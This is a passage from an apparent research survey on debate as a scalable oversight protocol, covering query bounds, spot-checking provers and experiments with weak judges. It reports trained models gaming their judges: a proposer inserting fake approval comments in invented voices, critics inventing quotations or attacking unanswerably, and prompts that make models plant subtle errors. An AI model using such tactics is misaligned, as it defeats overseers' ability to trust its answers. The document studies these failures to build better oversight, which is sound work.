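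### Why no protocol of this kind can do much better

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves a lower bound. If every split in a tree with d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d questions of human judgment to be right with probability at least 1 − ε. For a sensitivity of 4, three levels and an error rate of 5%, this is 58 questions, compared with 191 for the protocol. The bound holds for every such tree, including the easiest.

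The proof is based on how often the checker asks about each final subclaim. If the checker asks m questions, there is always a set of final subclaims that could reverse the main conclusion, but the checker asks about any of them with probability at most m/ρ^d. Changing the correct answers to exactly those subclaims would usually make no difference to what the checker sees. This holds even if the checker can read the whole tree, talk to Alice and get help from an honest Bob. The final subclaims must all be different questions, because if every leaf had the same question, the checker would need only one answer.

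The bound also assumes that human judgment is a black box, so the only way to learn how a person would answer a question is to ask the person. Bob's own questions count toward the total. Doubly-efficient debate is consistent with this bound even though its judge decides only one disputed step, because its challenger must check every step.

Real human judgments are less opaque than the black-box assumption implies. A model trained on many human answers can predict new ones, and a debater may already know that a step is false. Classical results such as IP = PSPACE show that verifiers can do much more when they can examine a computation's inner workings. Applying the same methods here would require "reading the code" of human judgment, which the paper considers implausible. It leaves open whether a weaker assumption about people, or a way to exploit Alice's limited computation, would allow a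 better protocol. Under the bound, any protocol for an obfuscated conjunction of 1,024 steps needs roughly 900 questions unless it relaxes the black-box assumption.

### Checking a single prover

All these debates need at least one debater who will defend the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* does without that assumption by using one untrusted prover and no opponent. It requires the computation to be robust, meaning that the result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. Its most efficient protocol for robust computations works like this:

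1. The prover carries out the whole computation and records every question for human judgment along with its answer. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint, which prevents it from changing the record later.
2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that the computation produces the claimed result when it uses the recorded answers.
3. The verifier opens 2/ε entries at random and checks each answer against human judgment.

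If the claimed result is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. The verifier then has at most about a 13.5% chance of missing all of them. With ε at 1%, the verifier checks 200 answers, whether the record has ten thousand entries or ten million.

This kind of robustness is a special case of low sensitivity in which every answer gets the same weight. The earlier example with 90 papers and one necessary premise has a sensitivity of 5, but a single error in its 91 answers can overturn the conclusion, so uniform spot checks would save nothing. The single-prover protocol also needs a complete description of the computation at the start, while Alice can invent the subclaims as the debate proceeds. Each approach covers some cases that the other does not.

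A second protocol in the paper needs just one query, but works only if a low-degree polynomial can represent all the answers. A database can be rewritten in this form, but human judgment is a poor fit because the query is a random point in a finite field, not a question a person could understand.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) removes the cryptography by restoring the prover to a saved state before each question, much as cross-examination uses saved copies of a debater. The paper measures the queries and time this takes on handwritten digits, replacing human judgment with a classifier that sees six pixels. The computation showed the classifier many random six-pixel views of an image and took a majority vote. The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries, even when the full computation used 67 million. At that size, the verifier took about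 an eighth as long as direct evaluation, and the prover about 60 times as long.

The vote makes this computation robust by design, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether arguments in science or law would be robust. The guarantee also fails if the prover can write to storage that the verifier does not rewind. This would be a serious problem with an AI agent that keeps files or sends messages.

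### What experiments have to settle

No one knows how many real questions have low-sensitivity arguments. *How to Avoid Debate* leaves the equivalent question about robustness to future work. An experimenter can begin to estimate how common low-sensitivity arguments are before running any debates, by having honest debaters write arguments for correct answers and calculating the sensitivity of every split. If a physics argument has 60 final steps and depends on all of them, detecting a single error with 95% probability takes about 180 runs, so the judge could just as well check all 60 steps directly.

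*How to Avoid Debate* suggests that many tasks could become robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but it does not make a long conjunction less sensitive. If a conclusion needs 100 steps and nine people approve each one, changing five answers on any one step would overturn it. The dual gives each of the 900 answers a weight of 1/5, so the sensitivity rises from 100 to 180. To lower it, the debaters need independent evidence for the conclusion, so that it still holds if a whole step fails.

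Experiments also need to test whether a judge can check the rule that combines the subclaims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* assumes that the rule is simple and easy for people to verify, and allows it to reject splits that are too hard to check. This assumption matters because Bob looks for errors only in the subclaims. For example, if most of the studies share a faulty dataset, sampling would not expose the problem, because Alice could describe each study correctly.

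The debaters could open the rule itself to challenge by adding to every split a subclaim that the rule is appropriate. In the example with 90 papers, this raises the sensitivity from 4 to 5. Over three levels, ρ^d rises from 64 to 125, and the number of runs needed for 95% detection rises from 191 to 373. The judge would then sometimes have to decide whether a majority of papers is good enough evidence for the claim, which may be as hard as the original question. An experimenter can test how well judges do this by giving them splits in which every subclaim is true but the rule does not support the conclusion, and measuring how often they object.

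## Choosing the questions, the debaters and the judge

A debate is useful only if the judge could not have answered the question alone, so experimenters create a gap between the judge and the debaters and measure how much of it the debate closes. How they create the gap also affects whether an obfuscated argument can occur.

### Three ways to create a gap

The experimenter can hide from the judge a text that the debaters have read (a knowledge gap), or use a weaker model than the debaters as the judge (a capability gap). The third option is to have lay people judge experts, as in the physics debates at OpenAI, where the judges lacked both the knowledge and the skill.

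Questions about a text that only the debaters can read give the experimenter the most control. The judge can be the same model as the debaters and still start with very little information about the answer. But a false claim about a text usually conflicts with a particular passage. If the dishonest debater claims that a letter never arrived and the story describes its arrival, the honest debater can quote that sentence and win. These questions therefore test whether debate gets missing information to the judge, and give the dishonest debater few chances to build an argument that the honest debater cannot refute.

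That changes if the text is too long for the debaters to read. Suppose a company's archive fills 1,000 folders, and the dishonest debater claims, folder by folder, that none contains an email approving a certain payment. The honest debater may know that such an email exists without knowing where it is. This argument has the same structure as the factoring argument. None of the experiments described below used a text of that size.

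A weaker judge isn't enough to produce obfuscation either, because the argument must also be too large for the honest debater to check. The known cases came from debates between experts with lay judges, but such debates are slow to run, and the judges learn the subject as they go. For a larger test, the most practical choice is probably to use a weaker model as judge and arguments that the experimenter has already shown to be too large for the debaters to check.

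### Consultancy as a baseline

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues to the judge without an opponent. In the usual version, the experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and the judge can ask questions. A judge who believes every consultant is therefore right 50% of the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, which introduced this baseline, describes it as a worst case of training from human feedback, where the people giving feedback cannot tell true answers from false ones. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use has a similar structure, because one person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer.

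In open consultancy, the consultant argues for whichever answer it believes. A judge who always agrees is then exactly as accurate as the consultant.

Beating consultancy is weak evidence that debate survives obfuscation. A dishonest consultant only has to hide the flaw in its argument from the judge, while a dishonest debater also has to hide it from an opponent. Debate could do much better than consultancy against ordinary lies and still fail whenever the opponent cannot find the flaw. Consultancy is more useful for checking whether the dishonest model is good at deceiving the judge. If it rarely succeeds as a consultant, its losses in debate are little evidence that the protocol works.

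### Debates about a hidden story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used human debaters. Nineteen people at New York University, 12 of them from its debate team, argued and judged questions about science fiction stories about 28,000 characters long. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset, and most people got them wrong after 45 seconds with the story but right with unlimited time. Each turn could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotation. Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.

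With GPT-4 in place of the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, a difference that was not significant. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one.

The researchers reported that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem, and suggested watching for them in later experiments on harder questions. But the setup gave debaters almost no opportunity to make such arguments. Both had access to the whole story, and each wrote at most about 2,000 characters over an average of 2.7 rounds. The researchers attributed 52% of the errors in human consultancies to "obfuscating the relevant evidence", but they meant that the consultant withheld a passage, which an opponent could fix by quoting it.

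Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same dataset with AI debaters and got much better results. Their strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection, in which it wrote 16 candidate arguments and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive one. The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer.

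| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story itself. As Khan and colleagues selected more strongly for persuasiveness, judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. This is encouraging because selecting for persuasiveness resembles what training would do. However, the arguments they selected from were at most 150 words long. A debater therefore had at most 450 words over three rounds, which is too few for an argument that the opponent could not read through.

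Much of the benefit also came from the quotations. Judges did best when they saw only verified quotations, less well when they saw both quotations and arguments, and worst when they saw only arguments. In a survey, 81% of the human judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotes. When Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that people had judged wrongly, they attributed 67% of the errors at least partly to the honest debater's poor use of evidence, and 9% to a confusing debate. They had no category for arguments whose flaw the honest debater could not find, and the setup was unlikely to produce such arguments.

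### Weaker judges on nine tasks

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether these results held beyond reading comprehension. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three tasks hid a text from the judge, and the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, gave the judge the same information as the debaters. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

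Debate produced more accurate judgments than consultancy. A harder comparison is with the judge's accuracy when it answers alone. With a hidden text, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but all the judges did better still when they could read the text directly. On the text-only tasks without a hidden text, the results depended on the judge:

- Gemma 7B did worse with debate than alone, probably because it was too weak to learn much from the arguments.
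- GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no statistically significant difference.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters, did worse with debate.

The results for the middle two judges are the best evidence of how debate works across a capability gap, and they suggest debate helped little or not at all. Kenton and colleagues think this may be because models have had more practice at answering questions than at judging debates, and that some training as judges might help.

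They also tried open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it believes and the other has to oppose it. Judges noticed much more often than in open consultancy when the first debater was wrong, but they were somewhat less accurate when it was right. A test of obfuscation needs to measure the same trade-off.

To find out why judges failed, the researchers read 24 debates that the strongest judge had decided wrongly. Twelve were about short logic problems, and in 11 of those the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw, but the judge did not act on it. This is the reverse of obfuscation, where the honest debater has no flaw to point to. The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions, and in half of them the dishonest debater had exploited an ambiguous question.

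Kenton and colleagues did not set out to find obfuscated arguments. Their tasks included GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions on which a debater might plausibly have used one, but none of the 24 debates used a GPQA question. Debaters also had at most 150 words per turn, and more rounds made no significant difference, so they had little room to extend an argument.

### Code, logic and mathematics in 2026

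More recent models can produce arguments that are much harder to check. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested these models on programming contest problems, olympiad-style mathematics and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. A proposer writes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and both may write rebuttals. A weaker model from the same family then judges whether the solution is correct.

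They measured macro-F1, which averages a judge's scores for recognizing correct solutions and wrong ones, so it penalizes judges who agree with everything. If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge who always agrees has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of 0.378.

| Task | Debaters / judge | Debate | Debate without rebuttals | Consultancy | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
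| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.777 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.741 | 0.729 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

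Elasky and colleagues count debate as an improvement over consultancy in five of the eight cases: both logic pairs, the larger Qwen pair on code and mathematics, and gpt-oss on mathematics. Accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points on logic, 7.6 on code, and between 2.5 and 5 on mathematics. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions.

The measured gain from debate depends on the baseline. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did just as well when it saw only the solution as it did with a debate. It did worse with consultancy, apparently because the consultant's further explanations persuaded it to accept wrong answers. An experimenter should therefore compare debate with the judge's performance on the solution alone, as well as with consultancy.

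Debate did not help when the judge was Qwen3-4B on either task, or gpt-oss-20B on code. These judges mostly summarized the arguments instead of checking them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did try. Elasky and colleagues describe this as a capability floor that varies by subject, which fits gpt-oss-20B falling below it on code but not on mathematics. They also say debate cannot help much if the judge is already as good as the critic at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

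Even the better judges may have been following the critic. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of the relevant cases it identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of this difference is probably because critics make mistakes on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues think the judge was likely "just rubber stamping", although it was prompted to check the solution itself.

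No debater in this experiment was assigned to defend a wrong answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the accompanying paper, includes a prompt that tells both participants they can win together if the solution is correct and the critic agrees. One commenter, who had worked on earlier adversarial debates, objected that this was "just a scaffolded grader." The authors agreed that it was not adversarial and said they wanted to test the zero-sum version too.

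A proposer could still have written a long, wrong solution whose error nobody could find, but only by accident. Even then, the critic could often have shown that the solution was wrong without locating the faulty step, by suggesting a difficult test case for code or pointing out that a puzzle answer did not fit the grids. The authors did not look for obfuscated arguments, though they plan to engineer failures of the protocol in later work.

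To test obfuscation with this setup, an experimenter would have to assign some critics to attack correct solutions. A judge who simply follows the critic would then reject many of those solutions.

### When the judge can check a few facts

One small experiment from 2026 suggests that letting a weak judge verify some of the debaters' claims can backfire. A model wrote page-long descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which could both read the description, debated each question three times. The judge, either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, saw only the debate, but could ask another copy of the 70B model whether the description supported a given claim.

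| Queries allowed | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Each percentage is based on 318 debates, except the one for 20 queries, which is based on 39. If the dishonest debater's real chance of winning had still been 5.3%, there would have been about a 12% chance that it would have lost all 39 debates. So the result is consistent with thorough checking solving the problem, but does not establish that it does.

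The experimenter read the debates that the judge had decided correctly without queries and wrongly with them. For the 70B judge, about 60% of these reversals happened because the answer to a query undermined a true or nearly true claim by the honest debater. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but no dispute, and the model answering the query answered "no" instead of that the text did not address this. A better fact-checker would remove some of these errors.

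In the other kind of reversal, the judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater more. This kind is harder to fix, and accounted for about 80% of the 8B judge's reversals.

The text was only a page long and the honest debater could read all of it, which left little room for an obfuscated argument, and the experimenter did not look for one. But the same mistake, giving too much credit to a confirmed fact, could make obfuscated arguments more effective. A few random checks of a long argument should hardly change the judge's opinion, but a judge who makes this mistake will conclude that the whole argument is sound. A test that allows fact-checking should therefore also include a condition without it, and the experimenter should measure the fact-checker's error rate first.

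### Questions that are hard enough but not too hard

In Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to become harder as the gap between an AI system and its overseer widens. Experiments have to imitate this gap with existing systems. The tasks need to be too hard for ordinary feedback to be enough, since debate adds nothing to easier ones. But the debaters still need to know the answer, because otherwise a failure may only show that the honest side had nothing useful to say.

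The suitable range can be narrow, and it moves as models improve. Elasky and colleagues abandoned four datasets because their models already solved nearly all the problems, and three others because too many of the answers marked as correct were wrong.

In a test of obfuscation, the debaters must also know the correct answer by a method that does not reveal the flaw in the argument. But if the judge can follow that method too, the honest debater can present it and win. An experimenter can avoid this problem by telling both debaters which answer is correct without giving reasons. This is artificial, but it puts them in the position of an expert who relies on intuition.

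Before running debates, an experimenter can check a set of questions and players with four measurements:

- On the main question, the judge alone should be not much better than chance.
- The debaters should know the correct answer nearly every time, or have it from the experimenter.
- When the judge sees a single final step from the argument, it should nearly always decide correctly whether the step is true.
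- A dishonest consultant should often succeed in fooling the judge.

The third measurement finds the capability floor in advance. Recursive protocols assume that the judge can decide the last subclaim. A judge who makes arithmetic mistakes, or loses track of a short chain of logic, will decide some debates wrongly even if the debaters play perfectly. The experimenter might then blame obfuscation for the judge's error.

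The fourth depends on the debaters. Developers usually train chat models to be honest, which can weaken the dishonest side. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when defending a wrong answer, and Kenton and colleagues suggest using models trained only to be helpful. If prompting is not enough, the experimenter has to train or select a better liar. The two debaters should be copies of the same model, differing only in the side they are assigned, so the result doesn't depend on which one is more capable.

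People are probably better judges than models for a final test, since debate is meant to help them. They were more accurate than model judges in every protocol that Khan and colleagues tried. Model judges are much cheaper, but they also prefer longer arguments, even when these are less truthful. Since obfuscated arguments are long, this bias could look like a failure of the protocol. Matching each obfuscated argument with an honest one of the same length helps tell the two apart. In at least some runs, the judge should also come from a different model family than the debaters, because models from one family may overlook the same mistakes.

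### Comparing four subjects

No subject area has everything a test needs. The main candidates differ in whether the experimenter knows the answer, whether the argument divides into subclaims, who can find a flaw, and how much the judge has to rely on human judgment.

| Subject | Known answer | Divisible argument | Findable flaw | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Usually, from tests, though test labels can be wrong | Yes, by function and by line | Often too easy for debaters, because one failing input refutes the program | Little, if the only question is whether the output is correct |
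| Formal proofs | Yes, from a proof checker | Yes, by lemma and by step | Immediately, unless the debaters have no access to the checker | Almost none |
| Physics | Yes, for textbook problems | Partly, since words can change meaning between steps | Sometimes by neither the debaters nor the experimenter | Some, for example on whether a principle applies |
| Open-ended research questions | Often not for years | Uncertain | Often disputed, even among experts | A great deal |

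Code is probably the best place to start, provided the experimenter chooses bugs that the debaters cannot easily find. If the debaters can run the program on ordinary inputs, the bug should affect only very rare ones. Random testing will not find an error that appears for a single input out of 2^64. The program also has to be large enough that the debaters cannot find the bug by reading it, which is harder to ensure with each new generation of models.

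Formal proofs offer the most reliable answer key, but a computer could do almost all of the judge's work better. They are useful for testing whether debaters follow a protocol as the theory predicts, though much less so for testing whether a person can tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one when both are in ordinary language.

Physics problems require that kind of judgment and still have known answers. Their main drawback is that the experimenter may not know where an argument's flaws are or how many it has. An expert would have to check every step of each argument in advance, which limits a physics test to perhaps a few dozen arguments. Current models are also familiar with many textbook problems, so a model judge may know the answer before the debate begins. Using lay judges, screened as in the OpenAI debates, avoids this problem.

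Research questions are closest to the intended use of debate. Elasky and colleagues want to move toward such tasks, including designing experiments, but are unsure whether their results will carry over because the arguments may be harder to break into parts. Khan and colleagues point out that a debate about a scientific question may need to draw on far more evidence than one short story. Neither debater could read all of it, which would make obfuscation more likely. But without an answer key, an experimenter could not tell whether the judge had been fooled. It makes sense to try research questions only after a protocol has worked on code and physics, and to begin with ones that later work has settled and the models have not seen.

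## Training or selecting a debater that tries to win dishonestly

A chat model told to defend the wrong answer often does it poorly, because developers train it to be honest. If it wins only 10% of its debates, the experimenter cannot tell whether the protocol is strong or the model is just bad at arguing dishonestly.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind prompted a model to lie. The prompt told the model to solve a mathematics problem in its hidden reasoning, choose one subtle error that would change the answer, and write everything else correctly. At first the model did this badly. One problem asked for the smallest whole number n such that n and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root, all rounded down, are different. The model reported that every case it tried had failed, then answered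 1,024 without explanation, which is wrong because the seventh and eighth roots of 1,024 both round down to 2. In other solutions it gave itself away with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer."

### Four ways to get a stronger liar

The easiest remedy is to give the debater better instructions. DeepMind prompts the debater to make an error that it knows about, which does not describe an obfuscated argument. An experimenter could instead give the debater Barnes and Christiano's recipe and tell it not to work out which subclaims are false. None of the studies described below tried this. Better instructions also won't help a debater that lacks the skill to carry them out.

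The experimenter can instead supply a finished argument with a hidden flaw, so the debater only has to present it and answer challenges. If the argument wins, obfuscation can defeat the protocol, even if this debater could not have invented the argument. A trained debater might still find a better argument if this one loses. The debater also needs practice defending an argument it did not write, and DeepMind's training method suggests a way to provide it. For each update, the system plays a debate up to a randomly chosen turn, keeps that part fixed and tries several versions of the next turn. An experimenter could put the prepared argument in the fixed part and train only the replies.

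Best-of-N selection, which Khan and colleagues used, needs no training. But it can only find arguments that the model already writes. If one attempt in 10,000 is a well-hidden obfuscated argument, a batch of 16 will contain one about 0.16% of the time.

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself by making outputs that earned a high reward more likely. Over many updates, the model can learn to make arguments that it would almost never have written originally. This is the most relevant test because debate has to work under this kind of training. But it takes a lot of compute and is hard to steer, because the debater learns whatever wins, which may not be obfuscation.

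In the DeepMind runs, the reward mattered far more than the prompt. The model told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as with an ordinary prompt. Kenton and colleagues think this was because solving the problem was the easier way to convince the judge. The opposing debater was told to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge, but it learned to attack correct solutions anyway because it got more reward when the judge rejected them. An experimenter who wants to train a dishonest debater therefore has to assign it the wrong conclusion and give it no reward for abandoning that conclusion.

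### Exploiting the judge

Training a debater against a judge often leads to judge exploitation, in which the debater wins by taking advantage of the judge's weaknesses, and the judge's approval rises but accuracy does not. A debater can do this with bold type, false confidence or long arguments.

Exploitation and obfuscation look the same in a table of win rates, but they need different remedies. A more careful judge would help against exploitation but not against obfuscation, because a debater facing an obfuscated argument cannot point to a flaw for the judge to check.

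### Early training on reading comprehension

Anthropic's Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update describes training debaters on stories from QuALITY that the judge could not see. Two copies of its Claude 2 model each wrote one statement for an assigned answer, without seeing the other's statement. The debater the judge favored gained the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, and the other debater lost the same amount. At the same time, Anthropic trained the judge on the correct answers.

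Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The debaters also became more convincing with training and with best-of-N selection, and combining the two made them more convincing still. But stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, so the improvement in accuracy seems to have come from training the judge.

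To reduce the problem of obfuscated arguments, Anthropic's wider plan would let a debate end undecided if neither side made a complete, convincing case. The judge would then not have to reward an obfuscated argument, but an honest debater with a long, correct argument might also go unrewarded.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used the same kind of question but let the debaters reply to each other. The researchers first trained Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, on existing debates by people and by GPT-4. The model then debated copies of itself. At each turn, they sampled two speeches from the model, played out the debate from both, and used the judge's final confidence to estimate which speech was better and by how much. They updated the model with a variant of direct preference optimization, a method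 that makes the better of two outputs more likely. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts.

Self-play raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Similar training for consultancy raised the consultant's success from 36% to about 50% without making the judge more accurate.

The trained debater's arguments probably became easier to check. They contained 96% more words quoted from the story, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself more after training. The debaters' methods also worked on a judge they had not trained against. Their win rates with the trained judge and with an untrained GPT-4o correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that the consultants had partly learned to exploit one judge.

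Rebuttals seem to have contributed little. Judges were right in 77% of debates, and in 75% of cases when they instead read speeches for both sides by consultants who never saw each other's arguments. They were also just as accurate after one speech per side as after two. Obfuscation prevents an opponent from giving an effective rebuttal, so a setup in which rebuttals hardly matter is a poor test for it. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might still find obfuscated arguments.

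### Selection on code, puzzles and formal proofs

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection as a cheap stand-in for reinforcement learning. For each question, a proposer wrote 50 solutions, a critic wrote 50 critiques of each solution, and the proposer wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. This produced about 52,500 texts and cost around $500 per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then gave a one-word verdict on whether each solution was correct. The proposer's score was the probability that this model assigned to "yes".

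The researchers could imitate different amounts of optimization without collecting more samples. Rank the 50 solutions by score, from 1 for the lowest to 50 for the highest. Best-of-n selection picks the solution with rank r with probability

(r/50)^n − ((r − 1)/50)^n.

The top solution has a 2% chance of selection with n = 1 and about an 18% chance with n = 10. The critic's selection works the same way, except that it favors low scores. The researchers calculated each solution's expected score after the critic's selection, then ranked the solutions by it. They could therefore optimize one side without optimizing the other.

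The main experiment used 28 questions that the proposer usually got wrong. They came from LiveCodeBench (programming contest problems), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F-Lean (formal proofs). On the puzzles, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. On code, the same method exploited the judge, selecting programs that had higher scores but were correct less often.

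Adding a critic reversed this on code. The judge approved fewer programs, and more of the selected programs were correct. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on code and puzzles. On formal proofs, the critic helped, but the rebuttal lowered accuracy and made the judge more likely to approve.

More rounds of debate probably made the judge harder to exploit because a model stronger than the judge was pointing out what to check. Extra computation does not explain the whole effect, because debate did better on code and puzzles than a proposer given the same amount of extra thinking. On formal proofs, however, the extra thinking worked better.

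Optimizing the critic by choosing the best of ten critiques made almost no difference to overall accuracy compared with using an ordinary prompted critic. Arcadia Alignment suggests that the proposer may not have been optimized enough to get past the fixed critic, and that there were too few samples to detect a small benefit. A follow-up analysis found that averaging over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, but that choosing the most damaging ones added little, except on code when there was also a rebuttal.

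The average combines questions with different results. A better critic did help on five of ten programming problems, because it could present an input on which the program seemed to fail. In one problem, the program used a wrong formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For a center with two neighbors, the formula gives 6. In a weak critique, the critic also calculated 6 and found no error there, and the judge scored the program 59%. In a strong critique, the critic calculated 4 and said the formula was wrong, and the score fell to 0%.

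The correct number is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first neighbor and an average of four more to reach the other. Both critiques miscalculated, and selection favored the one whose mistake happened to support the right verdict. The judge correctly concluded that the program was wrong, but based on a false calculation.

On another programming problem, the critic suspected that a search method could miss the best solution, but even its strongest critique did not include an input that made the program fail. Optimizing the critic lowered accuracy on this problem. Although the program was only a few dozen lines long, the critic was in much the same position as an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument.

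### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

At DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to act as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed and judged each exchange eight times. The proposer's reward was the share of votes that its answer was correct, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers compared this with training on the judge's votes without a critic, and with training on the correct answers.

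| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while the judge's approval keeps rising |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's votes alone and training on correct answers. The difference in peak accuracy was only about two percentage points, based on three runs without a critic and four with one. Debate's more important effect was to keep accuracy near its peak, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

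Some of this stability may be due to slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate of the judge-alone runs, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. Running the judge-alone condition at the lower learning rate would help show how much of the stability came from the critic.

Without a critic, the proposer learned to add fake comments to its solutions in which the judge or an opponent approved them. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

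One of these solutions concerned the order in which a secretary types nine letters. The proposer assumed the last letter would always be the first one typed after lunch, and answered 128 instead of 704. It then repeated in several invented voices that the reasoning was sound, and the judge accepted it. The mistake takes one sentence to explain, so this is judge exploitation rather than obfuscation.

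With a critic, the impersonation did not take hold, but the critic exploited the judge. In preliminary runs, it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, until the researchers limited them to 50, 100 or 150 words. When the researchers tried a weakened judge that could not reason before answering, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Giving the proposer a rebuttal made the weakened judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. But the proposer also began to use capital letters and make accusations.

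Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, explain why they mostly tolerate a dishonest critic. After training, they keep only the proposer's initial solution, so the critic may lie as long as the proposer learns to be correct. But they worry that the word limit could prevent the critic from explaining a subtle flaw. The proposer's solution had no such limit, so this would be a serious handicap against an obfuscated argument.

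The researchers also trained a critic with the answer key while keeping the proposer fixed. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. An obfuscated argument would have this effect, since a critic may know that a solution is wrong but be unable to show why. But the judge may just have been too inconsistent or stubborn, and the researchers did not analyze these critiques in detail.

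In preliminary runs, a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone, which seems to conflict with the results from selection. The amount of optimization may explain the difference. A long training run gives a proposer far more chances to discover what a fixed critic overlooks than choosing from 50 solutions does. The result from selection therefore doesn't prove that a fixed critic is enough.

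Another experiment from July 2026 found that debate training improved solutions but made judge exploitation worse. It used Qwen3-30B debaters on problems from MATH, a competition mathematics dataset, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proposer became more accurate than one trained on the judge's verdict alone. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. When the critic had two turns, it called the solution correct in the first, then attacked it in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply.

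The proposer could still improve because this training compares several attempts at the same problem. If a judge rejects 90% of correct solutions and 99% of wrong ones, correct solutions still earn more reward on average. The published results came from a single random seed. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the model could already solve most of the problems, and think the researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments) for that reason.

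### Harder to check, or only more persuasive

These studies mostly describe better use of evidence or exploitation of the judge. None of them shows that optimization produced larger arguments or better-hidden flaws.
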